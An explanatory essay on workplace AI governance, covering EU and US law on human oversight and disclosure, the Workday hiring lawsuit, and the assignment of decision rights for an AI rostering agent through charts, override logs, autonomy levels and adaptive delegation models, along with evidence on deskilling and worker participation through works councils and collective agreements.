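Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

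These duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 employers don't yet have to comply.

It is unclear how much a right to disregard a shortlist would help. The recruiter could reject all five applicants, but if the software hid the other 495, she would have nobody left to hire. The store manager has the same problem if she can reject three rosters but has no way to enter a fourth. Article 14 could sensibly be read as requiring the supplier to give the recruiter access to the hidden applications. However, its wording refers only to the system's output, and courts will have no cases on these duties until the duties apply.

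The European Union's Platform Work Directive has a similar rule on competence and authority. Unlike the AI Act, it also protects people whose job is to oversee automated systems from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing that job. This addresses the fear that stops people from overriding AI advice. Taking two points off someone's annual review for a mistaken override would arguably be adverse treatment, and the directive makes no exception for overrides that turn out badly.

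The protection covers everything overseers do in that role, so it should apply whether they wrongly accept the system's output or wrongly override it. That is sensible, since protecting only overrides would make it safest to reject everything. But it covers only people whom the platform has put in charge of oversight. A dispatcher who changes one courier's route because a bridge is closed may not qualify, and neither would a worker in the position of the cancer nurse at UC Davis, unless oversight was officially part of her job. National laws could define the group more broadly.

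### What people have to be told

The AI Act will require an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. The employer will also have to tell job applicants if it uses such a system to help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules are also postponed until December 2027.

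Applicants in the EU already have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if Article 22 covers the decision. The applicant in sixth place can therefore ask how the shortlisting works if leaving people off the shortlist counts as an automated decision, but she has a much weaker claim if it is only a preparatory step.

The European Union's directive is more specific, requiring a platform to disclose a system's main parameters and their relative importance, including how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. Job applicants must get this information before the selection procedure starts.

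Applicants may need to know the relative importance of each factor to understand why they were rejected. Suppose the shortlisting system awards up to 50 points for retail experience, 30 for a test and 20 for unbroken employment. One applicant gets 47 for experience and 29 on the test, but none for employment, because she spent two years recovering from an illness. Her total is 76, and the fifth-placed applicant has 82. An unbroken record would have given her 96 and a place on the list. She could work this out if she knew the weights, but not if the employer told her only that the software considers her work history.

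This information would also help the crew member in Lee and colleagues' interviews who suspected that the system gave the best stations to the fastest workers. Under the directive, workers can ask for these details at any time and must get them before any change that affects working conditions or the organisation of work. They can also ask for an explanation of a single decision and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If they request a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing.

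The platform must give advance notice of a change even when it comes from a supplier's unannounced update, which is another reason to require notice in the supplier's contract.

California's new law requires notice only after a decision. The employer must tell an employee who has lost her job that it relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used, but she has no right to know how the system compared her with anyone else.

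### Limits on the design itself

Some rules limit options indirectly by restricting the data used to produce them. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. These bans apply from the start of recruitment and cover any automated system that supports decisions affecting workers "in any manner". California's SB 947 forbids employers to use software to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability. From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 1883, prohibits AI surveillance tools that infer people's emotions at work, with an exception for safety.

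A supplier can comply with all of these and still build a discriminatory shortlist. In the scoring example, the system never recorded that the applicant had been ill, but it penalised the gap her illness left.

Discrimination law looks at effects, so it can apply when a system limits the options workers choose from. In 2020, in a case brought by trade unions, the Tribunal of Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's shift-booking system discriminated against some riders. Riders with higher scores could book earlier and had more shifts to choose from, and riders lost points for cancelling late, even if they were ill or on strike. The court looked at the system that had produced the riders' choices, even though nobody had refused any rider a shift and each had chosen freely from what was left.

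The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to act on this kind of finding. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which can include modifying the system or switching it off. The maximum fine is the same as under the GDPR.

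Even this duty applies only when somebody's rights are at stake. A shortlist that misses the best applicant through bad luck or poor design can be lawful, and so can offering a manager only three mediocre rosters. The law protects the people affected by a choice much more than the person making it. Apart from the AI Act's rules on oversight, almost nothing above entitles the recruiter or the store manager to better options.

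### Supplier or employer?

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the American software supplier Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting platform, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 one weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

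Mobley's main theory against Workday is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. US discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they also cover employers' agents. Mobley argues that Workday became an agent when employers delegated applicant screening to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let this argument go forward, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and found that Workday wasn't an employment agency.

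Workday replied to ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". This describes formal authority. The applicants allege that the tools scored and ranked them and in some cases rejected them automatically, which would give Workday considerable real authority over who got an interview.

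According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), Lin let most of the amended lawsuit continue on 22 June 2026, including claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. As part of the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment.

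Lin also let people from other states use Californian law. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants had alleged that the screening, scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, where it designs and runs the tools. For this purpose, it mattered where the supplier produced the options, not only where an employer made its final choice.

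These are rulings on whether the claims can proceed. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates or that Workday acted as an agent.

Making suppliers liable would have one clear advantage: they can see patterns that a single employer can't. Suppose 300 of the 500 applicants are under 40 and 200 are older, and the two groups are equally well qualified. A shortlist of five drawn at random would include nobody from the older group about 8% of the time, so one such list proves very little. The probability of this happening by chance for three similar vacancies in a row is about one in 2,200. An employer that hires one manager a year would need three years to collect this evidence, while a supplier with thousands of customers could have it within days.

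The best argument against holding the supplier responsible is that it may not have set the criteria. If the chain chose to award 20 points for unbroken employment and asked for only five names, the chain made the most important choices itself. A fair rule would probably hold each party responsible for the parts it controlled. Even if the court finds that a supplier was an agent, that wouldn't normally excuse the employer that used it.

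### Unsafe options and the duty to obey

Safety law applies more directly to the options. Under a 1989 EU directive, employers must assess risks at work and protect workers from them, and a worker's own failings don't cancel the employer's responsibility. If all three rosters leave one person alone with crates meant for two, the chain doesn't pass its duty on to the store manager by letting her choose one. The EU's newer directive explicitly requires platforms to assess the accident and psychological risks of their automated systems, and bars them from using those systems to put undue pressure on workers.

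In most legal systems, employees must follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions, which could include an instruction to accept the roster agent's assignment of a relief cashier. The 1989 directive also requires workers to take care of other people affected by their work, as far as they can, and to report serious and immediate dangers. A store manager who believes that every roster on the screen is dangerous should therefore report the danger rather than silently picking the least bad one. Her report would also make it much harder for head office to claim that it didn't know.

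### Duties that fall on a named person

Most of these laws put the duty on a company, but the UK's Senior Managers Regime also puts it on named individuals. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in her area, the regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

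The regime creates no special post for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that enforce it, said in its *AI Update* (2024) that the existing rules already apply to AI. Whoever is responsible for technology, risk or lending would normally be responsible for an AI system that approves loans. Firms have found this vague. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the regulator to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI systems in their area.

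A case about ordinary software suggests how the regime could apply to AI. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank was managing its supplier properly. A manager who relied on an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could face a similar penalty.

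This rule comes closest to Schrage and Kiron's idea that executives should answer for the environments in which their staff make decisions. The reasonable steps could include setting a sensible goal, testing the options and giving staff time to reject them, so the duty can cover how a decision is set up as well as the final choice.

However, it applies only to breaches of financial regulation. It is more relevant to a bank's lending system than to its recruitment software, and it doesn't cover retailers. At the retail chain, the store manager is the only person named on the roster, unless head office names someone else beside the agent's goal.

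## How do organisations assign these rights, and revise them as the AI improves?

Head office can name the person responsible for the agent's goal without waiting for a law. Organisations already have several ordinary ways to record who may decide what, and most of them are older than AI.

### Charts, thresholds and logs

The best-known tool for assigning decision rights is the RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and people across the top. Each cell shows whether a person is responsible for the task (does the work), accountable for it (answers for the result), consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person.

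If the chain's chart has separate rows for setting the agent's goal, limiting the screen to three rosters and choosing what happens if the store manager rejects them all, anyone can see that the manager made none of these decisions. A single row called "Saturday roster", with the manager accountable for it, would hide who did. The agent can do the work in a row, but a human has to be accountable for it, because software can't be penalised.

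Four other instruments fill in what the chart leaves out:

- An approval threshold limits what the agent may do alone. It might post any roster within 5% of last week's wage bill and ask the manager about the rest. But three cuts of 4% in a row lower the bill by more than 11%, so the chain also needs a limit on the total.
- An escalation path names who gets a question next, how long they have to answer and what happens if they don't. Whoever chooses that fallback can steer the decision.
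- An override log records what the manager chose and why. It should also record which rosters she saw, which one the agent recommended and which version of the model was running. Otherwise, nobody can tell after an injury whether there was a safe roster on the screen.
- Change control requires a test, a named approver and a way back before anyone alters the agent's goal, options or model. It should cover supplier updates, and also a shorter deadline for managers, which can hand the agent as many decisions as a better model would.

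### What companies and governments say

One New Zealand, a telecoms company, was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. The company deploys an agent only if it has a named business owner who is accountable for its results, according to *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from the research centre MIT CISR. For example, the chief financial officer owns the agent that reconciles accounts, and a finance leader on the AI team looks after it day to day. The company also tries new agents on small groups of customers first, and its leaders decided that getting a customer's price wrong is never acceptable.

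A chief financial officer is a sensible owner because they are senior enough to order a change. If the retail chain made a junior analyst the owner of the roster agent while an executive still controlled the wage target, the analyst would be answering for the executive's decision.

MIT CISR sorts decisions by how clearly the data settle the answer and how serious a mistake would be. Companies can automate decisions when the answer is clear and mistakes would be minor. When the answer is clear but mistakes would be serious, the AI acts within limits and a human "risk owner" has the authority to change it. When the answer is unclear and mistakes would be minor, staff can experiment. When the answer is unclear and mistakes would be serious, executives define the problem and the AI supports them.

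In that last category, the AI has a supporting role in "acting", which the briefing defines to include generating and evaluating options. An executive could therefore define the problem carefully and still choose from a list that leaves out the best answer. A decision can also change category. One NZ's marketing teams started by using agents to produce content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR treats this as a move from low to high risk.

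The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and its account of One NZ relies partly on material the company approved. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025) is broader, with more than 2,000 survey respondents. In an article about that research, MIT Sloan warns that many companies are deploying agents without fully addressing governance and accountability. Both the briefing and the survey depend on what people report, so an auditor could learn more by picking 50 past changes to an agent and counting how many the named owner had approved beforehand.

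Official guidance recommends much the same instruments. Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) sets out its four parts: organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable the people who use agents to use them responsibly. For the roster agent, this could mean a minimum crew size, a named owner, software that blocks unsafe rosters, and training for store managers.

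The framework is guidance rather than law. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry, MDDI, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable, but each company still has to decide which people. At the launch, the government also asked for feedback and for case studies of good practice, including on how organisations allocate accountability, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

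### Five roles for the user

An organisation that has named an owner and set up a log still has to decide how much the agent should do by itself. Engineers have used scales for this since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level one for undersea robots. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| User's role | How the work is divided | In the roster example |
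|---|---|---|
| Operator | the user directs every action | the manager tells the agent to draft a roster for eight people |
| Collaborator | both plan and act, and the user can edit the work or take over | she rewrites part of the agent's draft |
| Consultant | the agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | the agent asks about local events, then writes the roster |
| Approver | the agent asks only in risky cases, after a failure or where it needs approval | the agent posts ordinary rosters and asks about public holidays |
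| Observer | the agent acts alone, and the user can read its logs or switch it off | the agent posts every roster |

The store manager who picks one of three rosters doesn't fit neatly into any of these. She approves every roster, which is more than an approver does, but she can't edit one as a collaborator can. Feng and colleagues also ask how to prevent "meaningless approvals", a problem she would recognise.

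*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls as the agent's autonomy increases. This is sensible, but the roles describe only how a user and an agent share the work, not who chose that arrangement or who answers for the result. Suppose head office makes the store manager an observer because the agent has improved. She no longer has a say in the roster, but her name can stay on it and her bonus can still depend on Saturday's queue. So whenever the chain changes her role, it should also change the accountability chart.

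### When ability outgrows authority

People were thinking about how to divide decisions between humans and software long before AI agents existed. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) takes its central term from a 1993 paper. A newer difficulty is that the software's ability can change quickly after an organisation has decided how much authority to give it.

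Schrage and Kiron call this the learning-authority dilemma, which arises when a system becomes able to make better decisions than its formal rights allow. In the earlier example, the agent got 97% of ordinary Saturdays right and the manager, working alone, got 80%. If she keeps the right to decide those rosters, the chain gets fewer good ones, but if the agent takes over, people have less control over a system whose performance may decline.

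Schrage and Kiron recommend regularly evaluating such systems and deliberately expanding their authority when the results justify it. At the pharmaceutical company in their research, for example, the forecasting agent gained the authority to set and adjust revenue projections. Forecasts suit this approach unusually well because the company eventually learns its actual revenue and can score every forecast against it. Rosters are harder to evaluate because the chain never learns how Saturday would have gone with a different one.

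An AI system's ability can also fall below the authority it has been given, for instance after a supplier's update. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, suggest that a system should check whether it has the relevant knowledge for each case, and hand back some authority if it doesn't. In their example, AI inspects the paint on car parts by itself, but a person checks its decisions when a new part arrives. They haven't tested this proposal, and it depends on the AI detecting that something is new.

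### A model that adjusts authority each time

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) offers a mathematical rule for raising or lowering an AI's authority. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions about a situation that nobody can see directly. Dixon designed the rule for investment, but the steps are easier to follow with rosters. Suppose the hidden situation is whether trade is quiet or busy, and last week the chain put the chance of busy trade at 20%.

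1. **Collect the advice.** The AI supplies a probability for each situation, a recommendation and a statement of its own confidence. A "reference process" that the organisation has checked independently, such as an older staffing formula, supplies a second recommendation. Here, the AI puts busy trade at 70% and recommends 10 staff, and the formula recommends 6.
2. **Predict from the past.** If quiet trade turns busy 10% of the time and busy trade stays busy 70% of the time, the chance of busy trade before counting the AI's evidence is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22%.
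3. **Update.** Bayes' rule multiplies each prediction by the AI's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Busy trade gets 0.22 × 0.7 = 0.154 and quiet trade gets 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.234, so the new chance of busy trade is 0.154/0.388, or about 40%.
4. **Score the risk.** Dixon's measure, Belief-at-Risk, is *H(1 + D)C*. *H* is uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is how far the belief has moved since last time (the Kullback–Leibler divergence again) and *C* is the expected loss. If busy trade costs 1 and quiet trade costs nothing, the score is 0.969 × 1.102 × 0.397 = 0.42. Had the belief stayed at 20%, it would have been 0.14.
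5. **Choose the AI's share.** The model picks the share of authority, *α*, that gives the best balance between expected gains and several penalties, including one for relying on the AI when the risk score is high.
6. **Blend and store.** The final decision is *α* times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − *α*) times the reference one. The software saves the result and starts again next time.

A simplified version of the fifth step shows when authority moves. Suppose that following the AI completely would gain 0.8 over the formula, and that giving the AI a share *α* of the decision carries a penalty of *½α²* for departing from the formula. Ignoring the other penalties and the effect on later decisions, the model maximises *0.8α − α × risk − ½α²*, which gives *α* = 0.8 − risk. When the risk score rises from 0.14 to 0.42, the AI's share falls from 66% to 38%, and the blended crew falls from 8.6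 people to 7.5. The chain can round a crew to a whole number, but it couldn't blend two candidates for one job.

The belief in this model is about trade, not about the AI, and it comes partly from the AI's own evidence. If the AI puts the chance of quiet trade at 99% and is wrong, the estimated chance of busy trade drops to 0.3%, the risk score drops almost to zero and the AI's share rises to 80%. Dixon also tracks how reliable the AI's past evidence has been, but the formula that the model maximises has no separate term for this. An organisation would have to ensure that a poor record lowers the expected gain.

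### How Dixon tested it

Dixon ran 500 simulated markets for each of four kinds of AI. The table shows average growth per year.

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Like insurance, the model limits losses but gives up some of the possible gains. With the fragile AI, it limited the average worst loss to 12.5%, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. With the "perfect" AI, it captured only a third of the possible gain over the reference process.

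Dixon then compared the model with five simpler rules. It came first for three of the four kinds of AI on a score he calls governance utility, but he built it to maximise this kind of objective. On risk-adjusted investment returns, it tied on average rank with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of which he had deliberately made worse. As the quality of the AI's evidence improved, its authority rose from 26% to 76%, as it should under the model. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon says the replay isn't meant to find a good investment strategy, but an organisation that got worse results after giving an AI almost three times as much authority would want to know why. None of these tests involved employees, so they don't show how the rule would work with a store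 manager who has her own information.

The chain could start with a simpler method and directly update its estimate of how likely the agent is to make better rosters than the manager. Suppose it can work out afterwards whose roster would have been better on each Saturday when the two disagreed. If it starts with no opinion and the agent's roster was better in 12 of 20 disagreements, the probability that the agent is better in general is about 81%. If the agent's roster was better in 60 of 100, the same proportion, the probability is about 98%. Head office could give the agent the decision for that type of Saturday when the probability reaches 95%, and take it back if the probability falls below 80%.

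### Why the record runs out

Any such rule needs a record of how well the AI does, and the record has to be long to measure the most serious failures, which are rare. Suppose the chain wants to be 95% confident that the agent leaves someone alone in the stockroom in fewer than one roster in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 rosters without a case, because an agent that failed once in every 1,000 rosters on average would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. The chain's 300 stores would produce that many Saturday rosters in ten weeks, but a single store would take 58 years.

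For one roster in 10,000, the whole chain needs 100 weeks, and the supplier may well replace the model version before then. The chain could carry over part of the record if the new version passed the same tests, but short tests often miss rare failures.

These figures also depend on failures being independent. If the agent misreads a public holiday, all 300 rosters go wrong at once, and there are only a few public holidays a year to learn from.

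Giving the agent more authority also ends the collection of the data that justified it. Once managers stop writing rosters, the chain can't tell whether they would now do better than the agent. It could keep a comparison group by having managers write their own rosters on a random 5% of Saturdays, without seeing the agent's. These rosters, 780 a year, would go through the same safety checks. If managers are right about 85% of the time and the agent about 90%, a year of this would measure the gap to within roughly 2.6 percentage points either way. Three months would measure it only to within about five points, which is as large as the gap itself.

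### Losing the skill to take over

The comparison is less useful if managers have forgotten how to write a roster. Schrage told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that each use of an agent "strengthens some human capabilities while allowing others to atrophy". A manager who reviews three rosters a week might get better at spotting problems but become worse at writing rosters themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summed up the worry for gastroenterologists as "Could It Be Making Us Worse?" In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 endoscopists carried out without AI, before and after their clinics started using it for other patients. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can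 become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

This is a drop of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. Sánchez classifies this kind of evidence as a signal to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect.

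A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in each period.

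| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in the 2025 study. Most of the doctors did only about 100 examinations with AI, though a few experienced ones did more. The less experienced doctors were also still learning their job, which could have hidden a loss.

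The two studies give good reason to worry about loss of skill but don't establish that it happens, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from planning a Saturday. Marx and colleagues propose that companies occasionally give people tasks that AI could do, so that they stay able to step in. The 5% of Saturdays would also serve this purpose, but it gives each manager only two or three rosters a year. The colonoscopy research doesn't show how much practice is enough.

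### The roster example, completed

The table shows one workable way for the chain to assign these rights. The first column of answers covers the weekly roster, where the manager has time and local knowledge. The second covers mornings when two stores need the same relief cashier, where the agent's decision is binding once the agent has passed its tests.

| | Weekly roster | Relief cashier on the day |
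|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | the operations director, by name | the operations director, by name |
| Who changes the options? | the roster team, after tests and with the director's approval; a manager can add her own roster | the roster team, after tests and with the director's approval |
| Who may override? | the store manager, with a short reason | the store manager if someone would be unsafe; otherwise only the area manager |
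| Who reviews overrides? | the area manager, along with a random sample of accepted rosters | the area manager, the following week |
| Who answers for harm? | the director for the goal, the options and the time allowed; the store manager for her choice if a safe roster was available, and for running the day | the director for the assignment; the store manager for reporting a danger she knew about |

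The last row covers accountability inside the chain, not legal liability. For the stockroom injury, the area manager would check the log and take the case to the director, unless the store manager had time to write a safe roster herself.

If the agent keeps improving, head office may want to move ordinary Saturdays into the second column. The director should have to sign off on the change, with the test results attached, and the store manager's accountability should shrink on the same day. Moving Saturdays back should be much easier. An area manager who sees the agent misread a public holiday should be able to return the decision to her stores that morning and explain why to the director afterwards.

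## Who should have a say in designing the options?

In the arrangement above, the cashiers who have to work the Saturdays have no say in designing the options. There are good reasons to give the right to design them to senior managers, front-line staff, employees as a group, or an outside body acting for people who might be harmed.

### Senior managers

Executives choose what a system is for and have the power to change it, so it makes sense for them to control the options and answer for the results. This is the reasoning behind Schrage and Kiron's meta decision right.

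*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a Detroit case in which leaders had the authority but other people took the blame. Police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

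This is a good argument for holding leaders to account, but it also shows that giving them the right to design the options isn't enough if nobody can question them. The chain's board could ask the operations director about the wage target, but a cashier probably couldn't.

Senior managers also have little direct contact with the work. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) describes how a German retirement community with about 45 care workers made its rosters. Five team leaders, who also did care work, collected requests for days off in a paper notebook and drafted the monthly schedules. A central planner, a manager who did no care work, then checked that the drafts were legal and affordable.

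The team leaders sometimes swapped two people's morning and afternoon shifts in an otherwise finished roster because they knew what each preferred. The central planner would have had trouble doing this from his office. The people close to the work still made the proposals, and a superior checked them. The roster agent reverses that order.

### Front-line staff

Uhde and colleagues wanted to go further and let care workers write the whole roster. They interviewed five people about which parts of scheduling they enjoyed and why, and used the answers to design a tablet app. One of the five teams then used the app in a nine-month study.

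Earlier studies gave reason to expect benefits from self-scheduling, reporting that it helped people fit work around their private lives, improved cooperation and reduced staff turnover. Espinal Maya similarly reports a study of manufacturing in which workers' sense that they could influence AI-mediated decisions was the best single predictor of their wellbeing. That finding is a correlation, and it concerns workers' perceived influence, which may differ from their actual influence.

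But even in this project, the researchers heard more from planners than from the people they planned for. Four of the five interviewees were current or former planners or team leaders. The fifth was a care worker with no planning duties, and the researchers found his interview difficult because he had little experience of planning. Once the app was in use, workers who were cautious about their standing in the group or had a more spontaneous lifestyle used it less than others did. If free Saturdays went to whoever asked first, these workers could lose out even though no one had refused them.

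Staff may also disagree about what a good roster is. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues, 2020) found that care workers agreed a fair roster should generally treat people equally, but thought the team should negotiate over whose need was greater when two people wanted the same day off. An agent can easily give every cashier the same number of free Saturdays, but it can't take into account that one of them has a wedding to attend unless somebody enters that information.

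Leaving these judgements to each store would make the chain inconsistent, because its 300 managers would judge need differently. Some would also be tempted to favour themselves, for instance by leaving out every roster that had them closing the shop on a Saturday. And if a team ignores legal and economic limits when it schedules itself, some shifts end up overstaffed and others understaffed.

Writing local judgements down beforehand can make them more consistent. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people affected by a food donation service each build a computer model of their own views. The models then voted on how the service should match donations, which meant trading equity against efficiency. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs, and that the process made the outcomes fairer and helped to identify inconsistencies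 in how the organisation's own staff had been deciding.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), the models rank the possible choices, and a formula called the Borda rule combines the rankings. Suppose five people's models rank three rosters. A roster gets two points for each first-place ranking, one for each second-place ranking and none for third.

- Three models rank them A, B, C.
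- Two models rank them B, C, A.

Roster B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. No model ranked C first, but if C hadn't been on the list, A would have won by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some power over the result even when everybody votes, so a vote among the options doesn't replace a say in which options appear.

### Employees as a group

A cashier who objects to the roster agent's goal has little chance of changing it alone, and may not know that other cashiers have the same complaint. A collective body that represents them can compare everyone's rosters and negotiate over the rule that produces them. The argument for giving this body a share of the design right is that the options affect employees' pay, hours and freedom to organise their lives, whether or not employees know more than head office.

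In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them in their workplace. The Works Constitution Act, in the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, gives the council different powers over different parts of a system like the roster agent:

- The employer must inform and consult it about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, early enough for its objections to affect the plans.
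- It has a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends, how hours are spread over the week, and the introduction and use of devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.
- It must approve guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines drafted with the help of AI.

Consultation and co-determination differ in what happens if the two sides disagree. The employer can usually go ahead after a consultation, but under co-determination a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members to the committee, and an independent chair votes only if they tie. If all the members vote with their own side, the chair decides, so both sides have a reason to propose something the chair would find sensible. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the employer no longer controls the fallback, which is the outcome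 if the two sides don't agree.

The right to co-determine monitoring is broader than its wording suggests. According to the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, Germany's Federal Labour Court has ruled that it covers any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for. The roster agent's override log records what each manager chose, so it would probably be covered. The court treats the right as defensive, which means that once an employer decides to introduce something like electronic time recording, the council has a say in its form.

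Holger Schott, a works council member at the vehicle-parts maker ZF Wabco, told the union IG Metall that councils should use this right to rule out performance monitoring from the start. He said employees feel very differently about a "robot colleague" if they have to worry that it is watching them. In the retail chain, a council could accept the override log for investigating injuries but forbid head office from using it to rank managers. That would remove the pressure from a weekly table showing which managers agreed with the agent.

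A works council may not know enough to judge an AI system, so the Act treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer therefore can't argue that one isn't needed.

### What collective agreements say

Unions and works councils have also negotiated terms on AI. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes several.

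| Agreement | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Hilfr2, between a Danish cleaning platform and the union 3F (2024) | cleaners are employees; the platform takes full responsibility for algorithmic decisions and must explain and justify them; cleaners can contest them through the labour dispute system |
| Collective Agreement No. 39, Belgium (1983) | written information about major new technology, the reasons for it and its social impact, followed by consultation |
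| IBM's agreement with its works council, Germany | conditions for introducing, running and expanding IT systems, including AI |
| Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto, signed with its works council, Germany | AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights |
| Cross-industry agreement, Spain | clear information for employee representatives about AI used in hiring, evaluation, promotion and dismissal |

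Of these agreements, Hilfr2 makes it clearest who is accountable, because the company can't blame the algorithm or the person who passed on the algorithm's decision. But as Eurofound describes them, none of the agreements gives employees a vote on what a system optimises. They mostly provide information, explanations, limits and ways to complain, which are useful but leave the employer with most of the say over the design.

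Collective agreements provide only patchy coverage of AI and other new technology. Eurofound reports that only 20% of the unions in a European study had an agreement that addressed AI. The study surveyed 148 union representatives in 32 countries, mainly from service industries, according to WageIndicator's *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors*. In Spain, about 6% of agreements in 2023 (110 of 1,773) regulated the introduction of new technology of any kind.

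Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,634 U.S. union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one term on automated management or monitoring. Another 42% didn't know, so the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, if the others were right about their contracts. The most common term was a duty to notify workers, which 23% reported.

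Members who reported such terms were more likely to feel they had meaningful input into technology at work. Unions that involve their members more might both win such terms and give members more input, so the terms may not be the cause. Retail workers were among the least likely to report any terms, although they often work under these systems. Journalists seem better placed. Their union, NewsGuild-CWA, now has roughly 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, according to *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026). Most American workers, however, have no union.

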